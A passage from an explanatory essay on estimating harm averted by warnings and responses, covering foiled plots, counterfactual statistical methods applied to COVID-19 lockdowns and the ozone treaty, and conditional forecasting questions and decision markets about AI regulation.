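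Neither type covers a false alarm, which the editors discuss in an article for KCSI, the intelligence studies centre at King's College London. They treat the Iraqi weapons claims as a warning failure with terrible consequences. They add that a false alarm, or a successful warning mistaken for one, damages an intelligence service's reputation and may make it more cautious about warning again. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have described how agencies are blamed alternately for warning too little and too much.

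### Foiled plots

Police who foil a terrorist plot usually have better evidence that the threat was real than an army whose expected attack never comes, because they can seize the materials and question the plotters. Erik Dahl, an American scholar of intelligence, studied how the authorities discovered failed plots against American targets and found that informants, tips and ordinary police work mattered more than broad strategic analysis. In his view, preventing an attack requires precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen. Grønning and Stenslie agree that details matter but give an exception. A general warning that Russia wanted to buy sensitive Norwegian technology led Norway to give its government broad powers over such deals, and in 2021 the government used them to block the sale of an engine maker.

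The number of foiled plots can be much higher than the number of attacks the authorities prevented. The political scientist John Mueller argues that many of the plotters were incompetent and would have failed anyway, and that some had no working weapon, only a fake bomb from an undercover agent. Foiling 100 plots prevented five attacks if one in twenty would have succeeded, and 50 if half would have.

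Plots that nobody discovered in time offer a rough check, because they show what happens without a response. The bombs carried onto airliners in 2001 and 2009 and the car bomb left in Times Square in 2010 all failed to explode properly, which supports Mueller. But a gunman killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, and two brothers killed three with homemade bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013. The comparison suggests that the method matters, so a count that treats a plan to build a complicated bomb like a plan to use a rifle will be misleading. The comparison is imperfect, because the police may find some kinds of plot more easily than others, such as those involving large groups, which have more members who might talk.

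The clearest success in the editors' KCSI article is the 2006 plot to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, which British authorities disrupted before anyone boarded a plane. Even in this case, the first jury could not agree that airliners were the target, and prosecutors needed a second trial to convict three men of plotting to blow them up. The convictions established what the men intended, but not how many of the bombs would have worked.

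The dispute between Dahl and Mueller also leaves out people who never started a plot because they expected to be caught. No list includes these people, but security may have prevented more harm by deterring them than by arresting others.

### The adversary's own records

An adversary's orders, plans and minutes can later settle whether a warning was right when the absence of an attack cannot. They should show whether an attack was planned, whether somebody cancelled it, and ideally why. Captured German documents confirmed that Hitler had ordered attacks and then postponed them, frequently because of bad weather. The warnings were therefore right, but the defenders' response often had little to do with the delay. In Iraq, inspectors who could search the country and question its officials after the 2003 invasion concluded that Saddam Hussein had no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the warnings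 about them had been wrong.

Memoirs are weaker evidence, as Sadat's shows, because the writer knows how events turned out and wants to look good. The defender's papers can also help. The Israeli protocols can show whether Israel was responding to the warning, though not what Sadat intended. Even complete records may not explain a decision, because a leader can cancel an attack for several reasons without knowing which was decisive.

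When a threat has no adversary, there are no records of a plan or of a decision to abandon it. This is true of epidemics and of the computer failures that programmers prevented before 2000. For an epidemic, researchers have to estimate from data and assumptions how many people would have died without intervention. Where people misuse AI, investigators may find their plans and messages, although someone who gave up early because of a safeguard may have written nothing down.

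## Statistical estimates of the harm a response averted

To estimate how much harm a response averted, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They can base that estimate on other places, on the same place at an earlier time, or on a model of how the harm comes about. Four methods are common, and each depends on a different assumption.

### Four methods and what each assumes

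**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in a place that responded with the change over the same period in a place that did not. If harm goes from A<sub>0</sub> to A<sub>1</sub> in the first place and from B<sub>0</sub> to B<sub>1</sub> in the second, the estimated effect of the response is

(A<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>) − (B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>0</sub>).

The key assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that harm would have changed by the same amount in both places if neither had responded. The places can start with different amounts of harm, but the assumption can fail simply because one place is larger. Suppose harm starts at 100 in one region and 50 in the other, and mild weather cuts it by 20% in both. Harm falls by 20 in the first region and 10 in the second, so the formula credits the first region's response with averting 10 even if the response had no effect.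 Comparing percentages would give the right answer here but could give the wrong one in another case.

Juranek and Zoutman (2021), in *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care*, used a version of this method on Scandinavia, where Denmark and Norway imposed strict measures against COVID-19 and Sweden did not. Hospitalizations and deaths followed a common trend at first and diverged two to three weeks after the lockdowns. Juranek and Zoutman estimated that without strict measures the peak number of hospital patients would have been 2.5 times as high in Denmark and 3.5 times as high in Norway. The earlier common trend makes the assumption more believable, though the countries could still have diverged later for other reasons.

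**Synthetic control** is useful when no single place is a good comparison. The researcher takes a weighted average of several places, using non-negative weights that add up to one and choosing them so that the average closely tracks the place of interest before the response. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards. The key assumption is that the two would have continued to match without the response.

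**An interrupted time series** needs only one place. The researcher fits a trend to the months before the response, extends it, and compares it with what happened. Before the response in month *T*, harm in month *t* follows the line *a* + *bt*. Afterwards it follows

*a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *T*),

where *c* is the immediate jump and *d* is the change in slope. The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Warnings often break it, because governments tend to legislate in the same weeks in which frightened people change their habits.

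**A simulation of the no-response outcome** runs a model of how the harm arises, leaving out the response. Report 9 did this before most of the deaths had occurred, but researchers can also do it afterwards with better data. The key assumption is that the model's equations and inputs would still hold without the response, a situation nobody has observed.

### How a comparison loses the warning

Suppose harm would have been 100 in each of two regions. A warning reaches both and lowers it to 80. One region also passes a law, and its harm falls to 60. With 100 as the starting point for both, difference-in-differences gives

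(60 − 100) − (80 − 100) = −20.

The comparison gives the correct figure for the law, which averted 20, but leaves out the 20 that the warning averted in each region, or 40 of the 60 averted altogether. If the warning averts *w* everywhere and the law averts a further *l*, the calculation is (−*w* − *l*) − (−*w*) = −*l*, so the warning's effect cancels out, however large it was. The method is designed to remove influences that both regions share, such as a national warning. To measure *w*, a researcher would need a third region where nobody had heard the warning.

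An interrupted time series can produce the opposite error. If the warning and the law arrive together, harm in the region with the law drops by 40, and the analyst may credit the law with the whole drop. One competent study could therefore report that the law averted 20, and another that it averted 40.

American shopping data from 2020 show how large the difference can be. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone location records to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April. When they simply compared visits with and without a stay-at-home order in the county, the orders appeared to cut visits by about half. But visits had already fallen considerably before most orders took effect.

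They then compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, but in counties with different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, but neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. The estimated effect shrank to a little over 7%, and they concluded that legal restrictions explained only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which traffic fell. The reopenings support this conclusion, as visits rose by about 5% when governments lifted the orders, after dropping by about 8% when the orders began.

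The other 53 points should not all be credited to warnings. Visits fell further where more local people had died, and Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that the rise in deaths could correspond to about half of the total drop. People who stayed home because of those deaths were reacting to the harm itself and might have done so without any forecast. The data also measure shopping rather than infections, so they can't show how many deaths either the orders or the fear prevented.

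The 7 points may also understate the effect of the orders. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may treat a lockdown as a signal of how severe an outbreak is, so a law can also act as a warning. If the Illinois order frightened shoppers in Iowa, visits fell on both sides of the border and the comparison missed that part of the effect. In the two-region example, if the law also lowered harm in the neighbouring region from 80 to 75, the comparison would credit it with 15 instead of 20. Customers driving across the border to shop would make the orders look too powerful, but Goolsbee and Syverson checked for this and found no sign that people were travelling further.

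### The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted

The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted in Europe comes from a simulation. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied 11 countries from the start of the epidemic to 4 May 2020. Testing missed most infections, so they estimated infections from the deaths recorded several weeks later. From these infection numbers they estimated the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects.

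In the model, each country started with its own R, about 3.8 on average. R could then change only when the government introduced one of five measures: encouraging social distancing, asking people to isolate themselves, closing schools, banning public events, or imposing a lockdown. The model assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect everywhere, except that the effect of the last measure in each country could vary. By early May, the estimated R averaged 0.66, 82% below where it began. The estimated reduction from lockdown was 81%.

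Flaxman and colleagues estimated the averted deaths by simulating the epidemic with R held at its initial value. This simulation produced 3.1 million more deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) than the one with interventions.

The 11 countries had about 375 million inhabitants. If 0.9% of infected people die, as Report 9 assumed, 3.1 million deaths would mean that about nine in ten inhabitants caught the virus within a few months, and that nobody became more careful as others died around them. Flaxman and colleagues call the run "illustrative only" and say that R would have fallen even without government action, which makes the figure too high. They also say that the run leaves out the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, an error in the other direction. They do not estimate the size of either error, so the range of 2.8 to 3.5 million reflects uncertainty within the model but not about how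 people would have behaved.

People who cite the figure can easily omit this caveat. According to *The coronavirus response*, an article on the use of models in the pandemic, the Belgian state reportedly cited the study in a legal case as showing that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

Critics also objected that the model assumes R can change only when a government acts, so it must attribute every fall in R to some measure, even if frightened people caused it. The problem was visible in Sweden, which never had a lockdown but whose R also fell below 1. Critics who reran the published code found that the model attributed a 71% reduction in R to Sweden's ban on public events, but a reduction of less than 2% to the same ban in the other ten countries. When they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the model attributed most of the reduction to that one instead. The choice was partly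 arbitrary because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of the ban.

Most countries introduced their measures within days of one another, so deaths alone can't show which measures mattered. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* notes that the model therefore relies on a built-in assumption that a few large changes in R are more likely than several small ones. The paper's own reconstruction, which does not tie changes to government measures, suggests that infections in Britain were already declining before the lockdown. Other critics applied a model that the Imperial College team had used for American states, in which R depends on how much people move around, to Europe. In that model, lockdown had little or no effect. But lockdowns work partly by keeping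 people at home, so a model that already includes movement may attribute some of their effect to movement instead.

Flaxman and colleagues report that lockdown still has a large effect in every country when their model lets the strength of that effect vary freely between countries. This answers the complaint that they forced the countries to be alike, but in that version of the model the reproduction number, R, still changes only when governments act.

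Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, say R could also fall because the virus runs out of people to infect or because people change their behaviour voluntarily. The second explanation is the serious difficulty, since the first can explain very little here. Flaxman and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of the population had caught the virus by 4 May, and a large antibody survey in Spain closely matched their figure for that country. If 4% of people are immune, R falls by roughly 4%, not 82%.

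The total of 3.1 million depends less than the 81% does on how the model divides credit among the measures, because it comes from comparing the actual epidemic with one in which R never fell. The critics accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus. In the two-region example, this simulation starts from 100, so it counts what the warning averted as well as what the law averted. As with Report 9's 510,000, it is a mistake to credit governments with the whole amount.

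### Sweden without a lockdown

Swedes had heard the same warnings as other Europeans, and their government advised them to keep their distance and avoid unnecessary travel. Comparing Sweden with countries that had lockdowns therefore gives some idea of how much compulsion adds when people are already being careful. In the example, this added effect is the difference between 80 and 60.

In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) built a synthetic Sweden, a weighted average of 13 western European countries that all had lockdowns. They chose the weights to match Sweden's infections over the 13 days before any of these countries locked down, as well as its population size and its shares of older people and city dwellers. The best match was 30% Denmark, 26% the Netherlands, 25% Finland, 15% Norway and 4% Spain. Sweden recorded about 83,000 new infections by 1 September 2020, compared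 with about 21,000 in the synthetic Sweden, so they estimate that a nine-week lockdown would have cut infections by 75%.

Their headline estimate for deaths, a reduction of 38%, comes from a different synthetic Sweden. It matches early deaths instead of early infections and is mostly Belgium and Portugal. Each version gives a different answer to the other question:

| Synthetic Sweden matched on | Reduction in infections | Reduction in deaths |
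|---|---|---|
| Early infections | 75% | 48% |
| Early deaths | 27% | 38% |

The estimated reduction in deaths also depends on which countries are available for the match. When Born and colleagues left Finland out of the first version, the estimate rose to 82%, and when they left out the Netherlands, it fell to 26%. In all these versions a lockdown would have saved lives, but how many is very uncertain. As a check, they repeated the exercise for each of the other countries as if it, rather than Sweden, had been the exception. The gap between Sweden and its match was by far the largest relative to the gap beforehand.

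Sweden's infection counts are a weak basis for estimating the effect of a lockdown because the country tested few people in early spring. Born and colleagues found that a lockdown would have taken three to four weeks to make a difference. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* used several other measures, found an effect within one week, and attributed the longer delay to the lack of testing. Unreliable counts can distort any judgment based on a response's timing by making its effect seem to begin earlier or later than it did.

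Ege, Mellace and Menon (2023), in *The unseen toll*, avoided the testing problem by comparing deaths from all causes with the average for the previous five years. They estimate that a lockdown could have prevented up to about 4,400 of the 46,554 deaths in Sweden between late February and late September 2020, or about 9%. A related method gave about 3,100, but its confidence interval ran from roughly 500 to 5,700.

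Their match also has weaknesses. It relies mainly on mortality in the five months before the hypothetical lockdown, when few people had died of COVID-19, so it may not reflect how widely the virus had already spread. New Zealand, a remote island country, makes up 17% of it. Almost all the extra deaths were among people aged 65 or over, and death rates in Swedish care homes were reportedly five times those in Denmark. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how Sweden protected its care homes rather than the absence of a lockdown.

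Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a study that compared eight countries that had compulsory stay-at-home orders and business closures with Sweden and South Korea. The study found no clear additional benefit from the stricter measures in any of the eight countries. But it measured growth in recorded cases, which depends on testing, and a study with noisy data can miss a real effect.

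The Swedish studies may also understate the effect of lockdowns. Born and colleagues found that Swedes travelled less and stayed at home more without being ordered to, though they changed their behaviour less than people under lockdown. The researchers cannot rule out that Swedes did this partly because they saw the rest of Europe shut down. If so, Sweden benefited from other countries' lockdowns, and the comparison leaves out that benefit.

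Born and colleagues contrast their estimates with the roughly 95% reduction in deaths that Flaxman and colleagues attributed to government measures. Much of the difference arises because the 95% is relative to a Europe in which nobody responds, while the 38% is relative to a Sweden in which people had already changed their behavior. Both could be right, but neither measures how many deaths the warnings prevented.

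### The world without the Montreal Protocol

The best evidence that a response averted a large harm concerns the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting gases and production had grown by 3% a year. That world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The losses over the poles last all year instead of one season. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stays roughly constant until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that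 causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

Paul Young of Lancaster University and colleagues extended the simulation to plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021). Strong ultraviolet radiation damages plants, so they take up less carbon dioxide. According to Eos, plants at the end of the simulation, around 2100, absorbed 15% as much carbon as in a world with the treaty. Young and colleagues varied the assumed severity of the damage and estimated that plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, which could have caused an additional 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* gives a higher figure of 2.5°C, which also includes the warming from CFCs themselves, as they are powerful greenhouse gases.

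These simulations look further ahead than the epidemic models, yet they are more convincing because scientists know how the harm occurs. Ultraviolet light breaks up CFC molecules high in the atmosphere and releases chlorine, which then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom is unchanged by the reaction and can react again, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. Newman and colleagues note that laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and models all support the link between these gases and ozone loss. Chlorine reacts with ozone the same way whether or not anyone has published a forecast. In an epidemic model, the rate of spread depends every day on how frightened people are, whereas in the ozone model human behaviour matters mainly through the amount of gas that factories produce.

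The ozone case also passes the other tests that can be applied to a worldwide danger. The seasonal hole over Antarctica was an early sign of harm, and ozone-depleting gases began to decline after governments restricted them. In Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, Newman says the gases are declining "as we expected".

The growth rate is the weakest assumption. UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* confirms that the later study also used 3% a year. At that rate, production in 2065 is ten times that of 1987, but at 1% it only doubles. Governments are also unlikely to have done nothing for decades while ultraviolet radiation doubled. The figure for 2020 is therefore a better guide to averted harm than the figure for 2065, because it leaves less time for growth to slow or for people to react to the damage. Ozone loss would have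 been serious in either case, although its size is uncertain.

Like the estimate of 3.1 million deaths, the simulations show only the combined effect of all the responses. They can't separate the effects of the treaty, earlier national bans, and customers who had already given up spray cans because of the warning.

### What a study of AI would need

Nobody has equations this reliable for how people misuse AI, so a study of averted harm would have to rely mostly on comparisons. The most useful data would come from safeguards that reach different groups at different times. Suppose criminals use AI to clone people's voices and trick their relatives into sending money. If a developer blocked voice cloning without consent in one country in January and in another in June, researchers could compare the two countries between those dates. If the developer blocked it everywhere on the day it released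 a better model, they couldn't separate the safeguard's effect from the new model's.

Laws that differ between states could serve the same purpose, but only if companies behave differently in each state. A developer may find it cheaper to apply the strictest state's rules to the whole country. A comparison would then show no difference between states, and the law would appear to have accomplished nothing even if it had reduced fraud everywhere. Researchers would need to record what companies changed and where, just as Goolsbee and Syverson had to collect county orders because the state-level records omitted many of them.

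Criminals can also switch to another developer's model or to an open-weight one. A developer that counts only misuse of its own service may see a steep fall even though the number of victims stays the same, so the study should measure harm to the public.

Incident counts are useful only if the share of incidents that people report remains stable. Suppose there are 1,000 voice-cloning frauds a year and victims report 20% of them, which gives 200 reports. A new law cuts frauds to 700 but also sets up a hotline, and the share reported doubles to 40%. The count rises by 40%, to 280, even though fraud fell by 30%. News coverage can have the same effect, because a warning that makes people more careful may also make them more likely to recognise and report a fraud. One remedy is to use a total that doesn't depend on anyone identifying the cause, as Ege and colleagues did with deaths. For fraud,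 this might be all the money that bank customers lose to impostors, whether or not AI was involved.

Even a good study of this kind would measure only what the safeguard or the law added, because most people in both groups would have heard the same warnings about AI. To estimate the effect of a warning, researchers would have to control who receives it first. A bank could warn a randomly chosen half of its customers about cloned voices in March and the rest in June, then compare the two groups' losses in April and May. The estimate would be too low if customers in the first group passed the warning to the second.

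## Forecasting tournaments and markets: conditional and counterfactual questions

Researchers usually estimate averted harm after the event, using data that others happened to collect. Forecasters can instead state beforehand what they expect to happen with and without a response. They can do so in forecasting tournaments, whose organisers score people's probabilities against what happens, or in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30%.

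Forecasting tournaments and markets depend on questions that somebody can resolve, which is a problem for warnings. The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that once people have acted, nobody can resolve a forecast that assumed they would not. Conditional questions avoid part of this difficulty by asking for a forecast for each case and scoring only the one for the case that occurs.

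### Writing a conditional question

A conditional question needs a condition, an outcome, dates for both, and the sources that will settle them. It also needs a rule for what happens if the condition fails. Usually the platform annuls the question, so forecasters receive no score and traders get their money back.

Suppose a platform wants to know, in late 2026, how a law on safety testing would affect the risk of cyberattacks by AI systems. It could publish this pair:

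| | With the testing law | Without the testing law |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | On 31 December 2027, a US federal law is in force that bars developers from releasing an AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until it passes an independent security test | No such law is in force on that date |
| Outcome | During 2028 or 2029, a cyberattack in which an AI system carried out most of the steps causes at least $1 billion of damage in the United States | The same |
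| Source for the condition | The published text of federal laws and court orders | The same |
| Source for the outcome | A report by the federal cybersecurity agency or, if it publishes none by 30 June 2030, a majority vote of three experts named when the question opens | The same |
| Annulled if | No such law is in force on 31 December 2027 | Such a law is in force on that date |

The condition requires the law to be "in force" because a law that Congress passes in 2027 but that takes effect in 2030 could not prevent an attack in 2028. The outcome period begins after the condition's date, so an attack during that period cannot have prompted the law. Companies may run tests voluntarily even without the law. A platform that wants a forecast for a world without any testing therefore has to specify that, and it would then need a way to find out what companies do in private.

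Suppose a forecaster gives such an attack a 4% chance if Congress passes the law and a 7% chance if it doesn't. If Congress doesn't pass the law and no attack occurs, her second forecast earns a Brier score of 0.07² = 0.0049. The platform annuls the first, and nobody will ever know whether 4% was a good forecast.

### Annulment in practice

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, recently ran two pairs of conditional questions about AI whose conditions were not met. In *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 people forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Their combined forecast was May 2030 if three laboratories constrained their systems' capabilities before 2026, and April 2028 if they did not. Because the laboratories did not, Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast. In *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 12 forecasters expected AI systems capable of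 developing AI software by July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power, and by April 2027 otherwise.

In both cases, the platform annulled the forecast that assumed restraint, which is the one a government considering restraint would most want to check. Two pairs with so few forecasters can't show how often conditional questions about AI end in annulment, but annulment is the normal result for policies that are unlikely to pass. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on whether the US government would enact substantive AI regulation before 1 January 2026. With 26 days left, the consensus was 1%. Another question conditional on that law, opened at that point, would have had about a 99% chance of being annulled.

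Forecasters have less incentive to think carefully about a question that is unlikely to be scored. If an hour of research would improve a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.05, but the question has only a 1% chance of being scored, the expected improvement is 0.0005, and she would do better to spend the hour on something else.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead anyone who reads them as advice. Suppose alarming evidence about AI has a 30% chance of appearing. The government has an 80% chance of regulating if the evidence appears and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Without regulation, the risk of disaster is 20% if the evidence appears and 2% if it doesn't. Regulation halves the risk in either case, to 10% or 1%.

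The government regulates after alarming evidence with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and without it with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability of a disaster given regulation is therefore

(0.24 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.01) / (0.24 + 0.07) ≈ 8.0%.

The government fails to regulate after alarming evidence with probability 0.06, and fails to regulate without it with probability 0.63. The probability of a disaster given no regulation is

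(0.06 × 0.20 + 0.63 × 0.02) / (0.06 + 0.63) ≈ 3.6%.

A forecaster who wants a good score should give these figures, and over many such cases the outcomes would match them. Yet an official who compared them might conclude that regulation more than doubles the risk, when regulation always halves it. The risk is higher in the cases with regulation because regulation usually follows alarming evidence. About 77% of the cases with regulation follow such evidence, compared with 9% of the cases without regulation.

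The risk would be 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7% if the government always regulated, whatever the evidence, and 7.4% if it never did. The official needs these two figures, but neither is in the conditional pair.

The pair can also make regulation look more effective than it is. If governments regulate mainly when the industry is weak and the technology is advancing slowly, regulation will be a sign that the danger is already low. The first Metaculus pair likewise does not forecast that restraint by three laboratories would delay artificial general intelligence by two years, because laboratories might be most likely to hold back when their systems are becoming dangerous quickly. Restraint might then cause a longer delay than the two dates suggest.

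*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the pandemic. A forecaster may be convinced that mask mandates save lives and still expect more deaths if the government imposes one, because it is most likely to do so when the epidemic is severe.

### Adding the evidence to the condition

One remedy is to make the alarming evidence part of the condition. Forecasters then answer four questions instead of two:

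| | Forecast with regulation | Forecast without regulation | Chance that each question counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence appears | 10% | 20% | 24% and 6% |
| No alarming evidence appears | 1% | 2% | 7% and 63% |

Each row now shows that regulation halves the risk. But the platform will annul three of the four questions, and the one about ignoring alarming evidence, perhaps the most important, has only a 6% chance of being scored. Forecasters also put less effort into each question.

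The question writer must also define "alarming" before anyone has seen the evidence. If the term covers both worrying test results and a near-disaster, and governments regulate mainly after near-disasters, the distortion returns within the first row. Evidence that officials keep secret is a worse problem, because nobody can write a public condition about it.

### Asking close to the decision

Another remedy is to ask the question closer to the decision. If forecasters answer just before a vote, they already know whether alarming evidence has appeared. They then learn little more about the danger from the vote, so the difference between their forecasts with and without the law is closer to the law's effect. But these forecasts come too late for officials who want to plan or draft a better law, and forecasters may still infer from a vote what legislators heard in private.

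Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to imagine that the policy starts immediately, with everything else unchanged, so they don't need to consider why a government would adopt it. If the policy started a year later, forecasters would have to estimate its effect for every way the year might go. Karger and colleagues compare the forecast for an immediate start with one for the world as it stands, which may include some chance that the government adopts the policy anyway. The difference is therefore the predicted effect of adopting the policy now, which isn't the same as its effect compared with never adopting it.

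This version of the question will almost never resolve, because governments rarely adopt a policy on the day a forecaster imagines. Organisers therefore need another way to reward accuracy.

### Decision markets and the case for a lottery

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on the outcome of each option and the prices guide the choice. For the testing law, one contract would pay $1 if a major attack occurred after the law took effect, and another would pay $1 if one occurred without the law. Traders would get their money back on the contract whose condition was not met.

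If the government uses these prices as advice and also reacts to alarming evidence, they can mislead in the same way as the 8.0% and 3.6% forecasts. A lottery removes this problem. Suppose the government announces that 5% of the time it will decide whether to regulate by a random draw, and that contracts will count only in those cases. The draw is unrelated to the evidence, so traders should price the contracts at 3.7 cents with regulation and 7.4 cents without.

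A lottery can also make honesty worthwhile. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision-maker can check only the forecasts for the chosen option, which may give an expert a reason to steer the choice. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash use the example of a television network that can air only one of two programmes in a slot and never learns how many people would have watched the other.

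The stakes are higher when the options carry a risk of disaster. Suppose an expert thinks plan A has a 30% risk and plan B a 95% risk, and officials will choose whichever plan she rates safer. If she is honest, they choose A, and her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she says 99% for A and 95% for B, they choose B, and her expected score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Since lower scores are better, she gains by steering officials towards an almost certain disaster, because its outcome is easier to predict.

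Now suppose the officials choose the plan she rates safer 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and we divide her score by the probability of the choice they made. A rarely chosen plan counts for more when they choose it, so her expected score is the sum of her expected scores on both plans, whichever she recommends. An honest forecast gives her 0.21 + 0.0475, or about 0.26. The lie about plan A gives her about 0.73, so lying no longer improves her score.

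Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a method that strictly rewards honest forecasts must give every option some chance of being chosen. In this example, officials must choose the plan with the 95% risk one time in ten. They could choose it less often, but they would then have to multiply the score by a larger number whenever they did. Few governments would let a lottery decide whether to impose a moratorium on AI, however small the chance of the riskier plan, and voters would be right to object if a draw selected a plan that everyone considered reckless. A lottery is more acceptable when the stakes are lower and the choice recurs, as when a regulator decides which of several similar companies to inspect first.

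Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert to recommend an option instead of forecasting the outcome of each one. For a broad range of aims, the decision-maker can reward the expert in a way that draws out the best recommendation without a lottery. The officials would then have a recommendation, but not a reliable estimate of how much harm the recommended option averts.

### When nothing resolves

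No one will observe the answers to some questions, such as how many attacks would have occurred if developers had added no safeguards. Others resolve too late for traders to collect on a correct bet, such as a bet that humans will go extinct.

In reciprocal scoring, organisers split forecasters into two teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The idea is that if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, aiming for the truth is the best way to match them. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, one that people can settle on without communicating.

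But people can settle on other answers too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all write zero, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if they know that at least one of them will do the serious work, and expect that work to lead everyone to the same figure, they can no longer expect to win with the other two answers.

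Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), and a third prizes by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

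This is good evidence that the reward makes people try, but weaker evidence about counterfactual questions. Participants who wanted to match the panel could look up current prices and case numbers, which were also a good guide to the outcome. But the panel might be wrong about a world without safeguards, and no data would reveal the error.

The same researchers ran a tournament on such questions. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American deaths 11 policies and two combinations of policies would each prevent. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest.

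Agreement between the teams is not evidence that they were right, since they read many of the same models and news reports. Their forecasts of total deaths, which did resolve, were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. The teams' estimates of the policies' effects might still have been sound, but these errors show that forecasters can agree and all be wrong by a wide margin.

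The method also discourages people from using what only they know. A forecaster who has read an important but obscure report should ignore it if she expects the other team to have missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. But a single person who found it would still have to persuade enough teammates to move the median. Much of the best evidence about AI is in companies' unpublished tests, which a larger team of outsiders would be no more likely to find.

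Reciprocal scores can be hard to interpret, as a 2022 tournament on existential risk shows. According to Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used reciprocal scoring for the tournament's questions about years after 2030. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among experts in the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median was 0.24%.

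Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect familiarity rather than insight into AI. This weakens the interpretation that the better forecasters were less worried. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still propose using such scores more widely, including to judge which measures would reduce a risk. That seems a reasonable way to reward effort, but not to prove who is right.

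A simpler option is to let an expert panel decide what would have happened. The gap between 0.38% and 3% suggests how much the verdict could depend on who is on the panel, so the organisers should name the members in advance and choose people from both sides. Forecasters would still be predicting what the panel will say, and knowing that the outcome was uneventful may influence the panel.

The last option is for both sides to agree on a model before the outcome is known, and to resolve the question by running that model with the response removed. This prevents either side from choosing a convenient method afterwards. But if the model is wrong, the resolution may be wrong too. No model of AI misuse is as reliable as the one for the ozone layer, so the two sides might settle the bet and still disagree about what would have happened without the response.

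### Finding out what people disagree about

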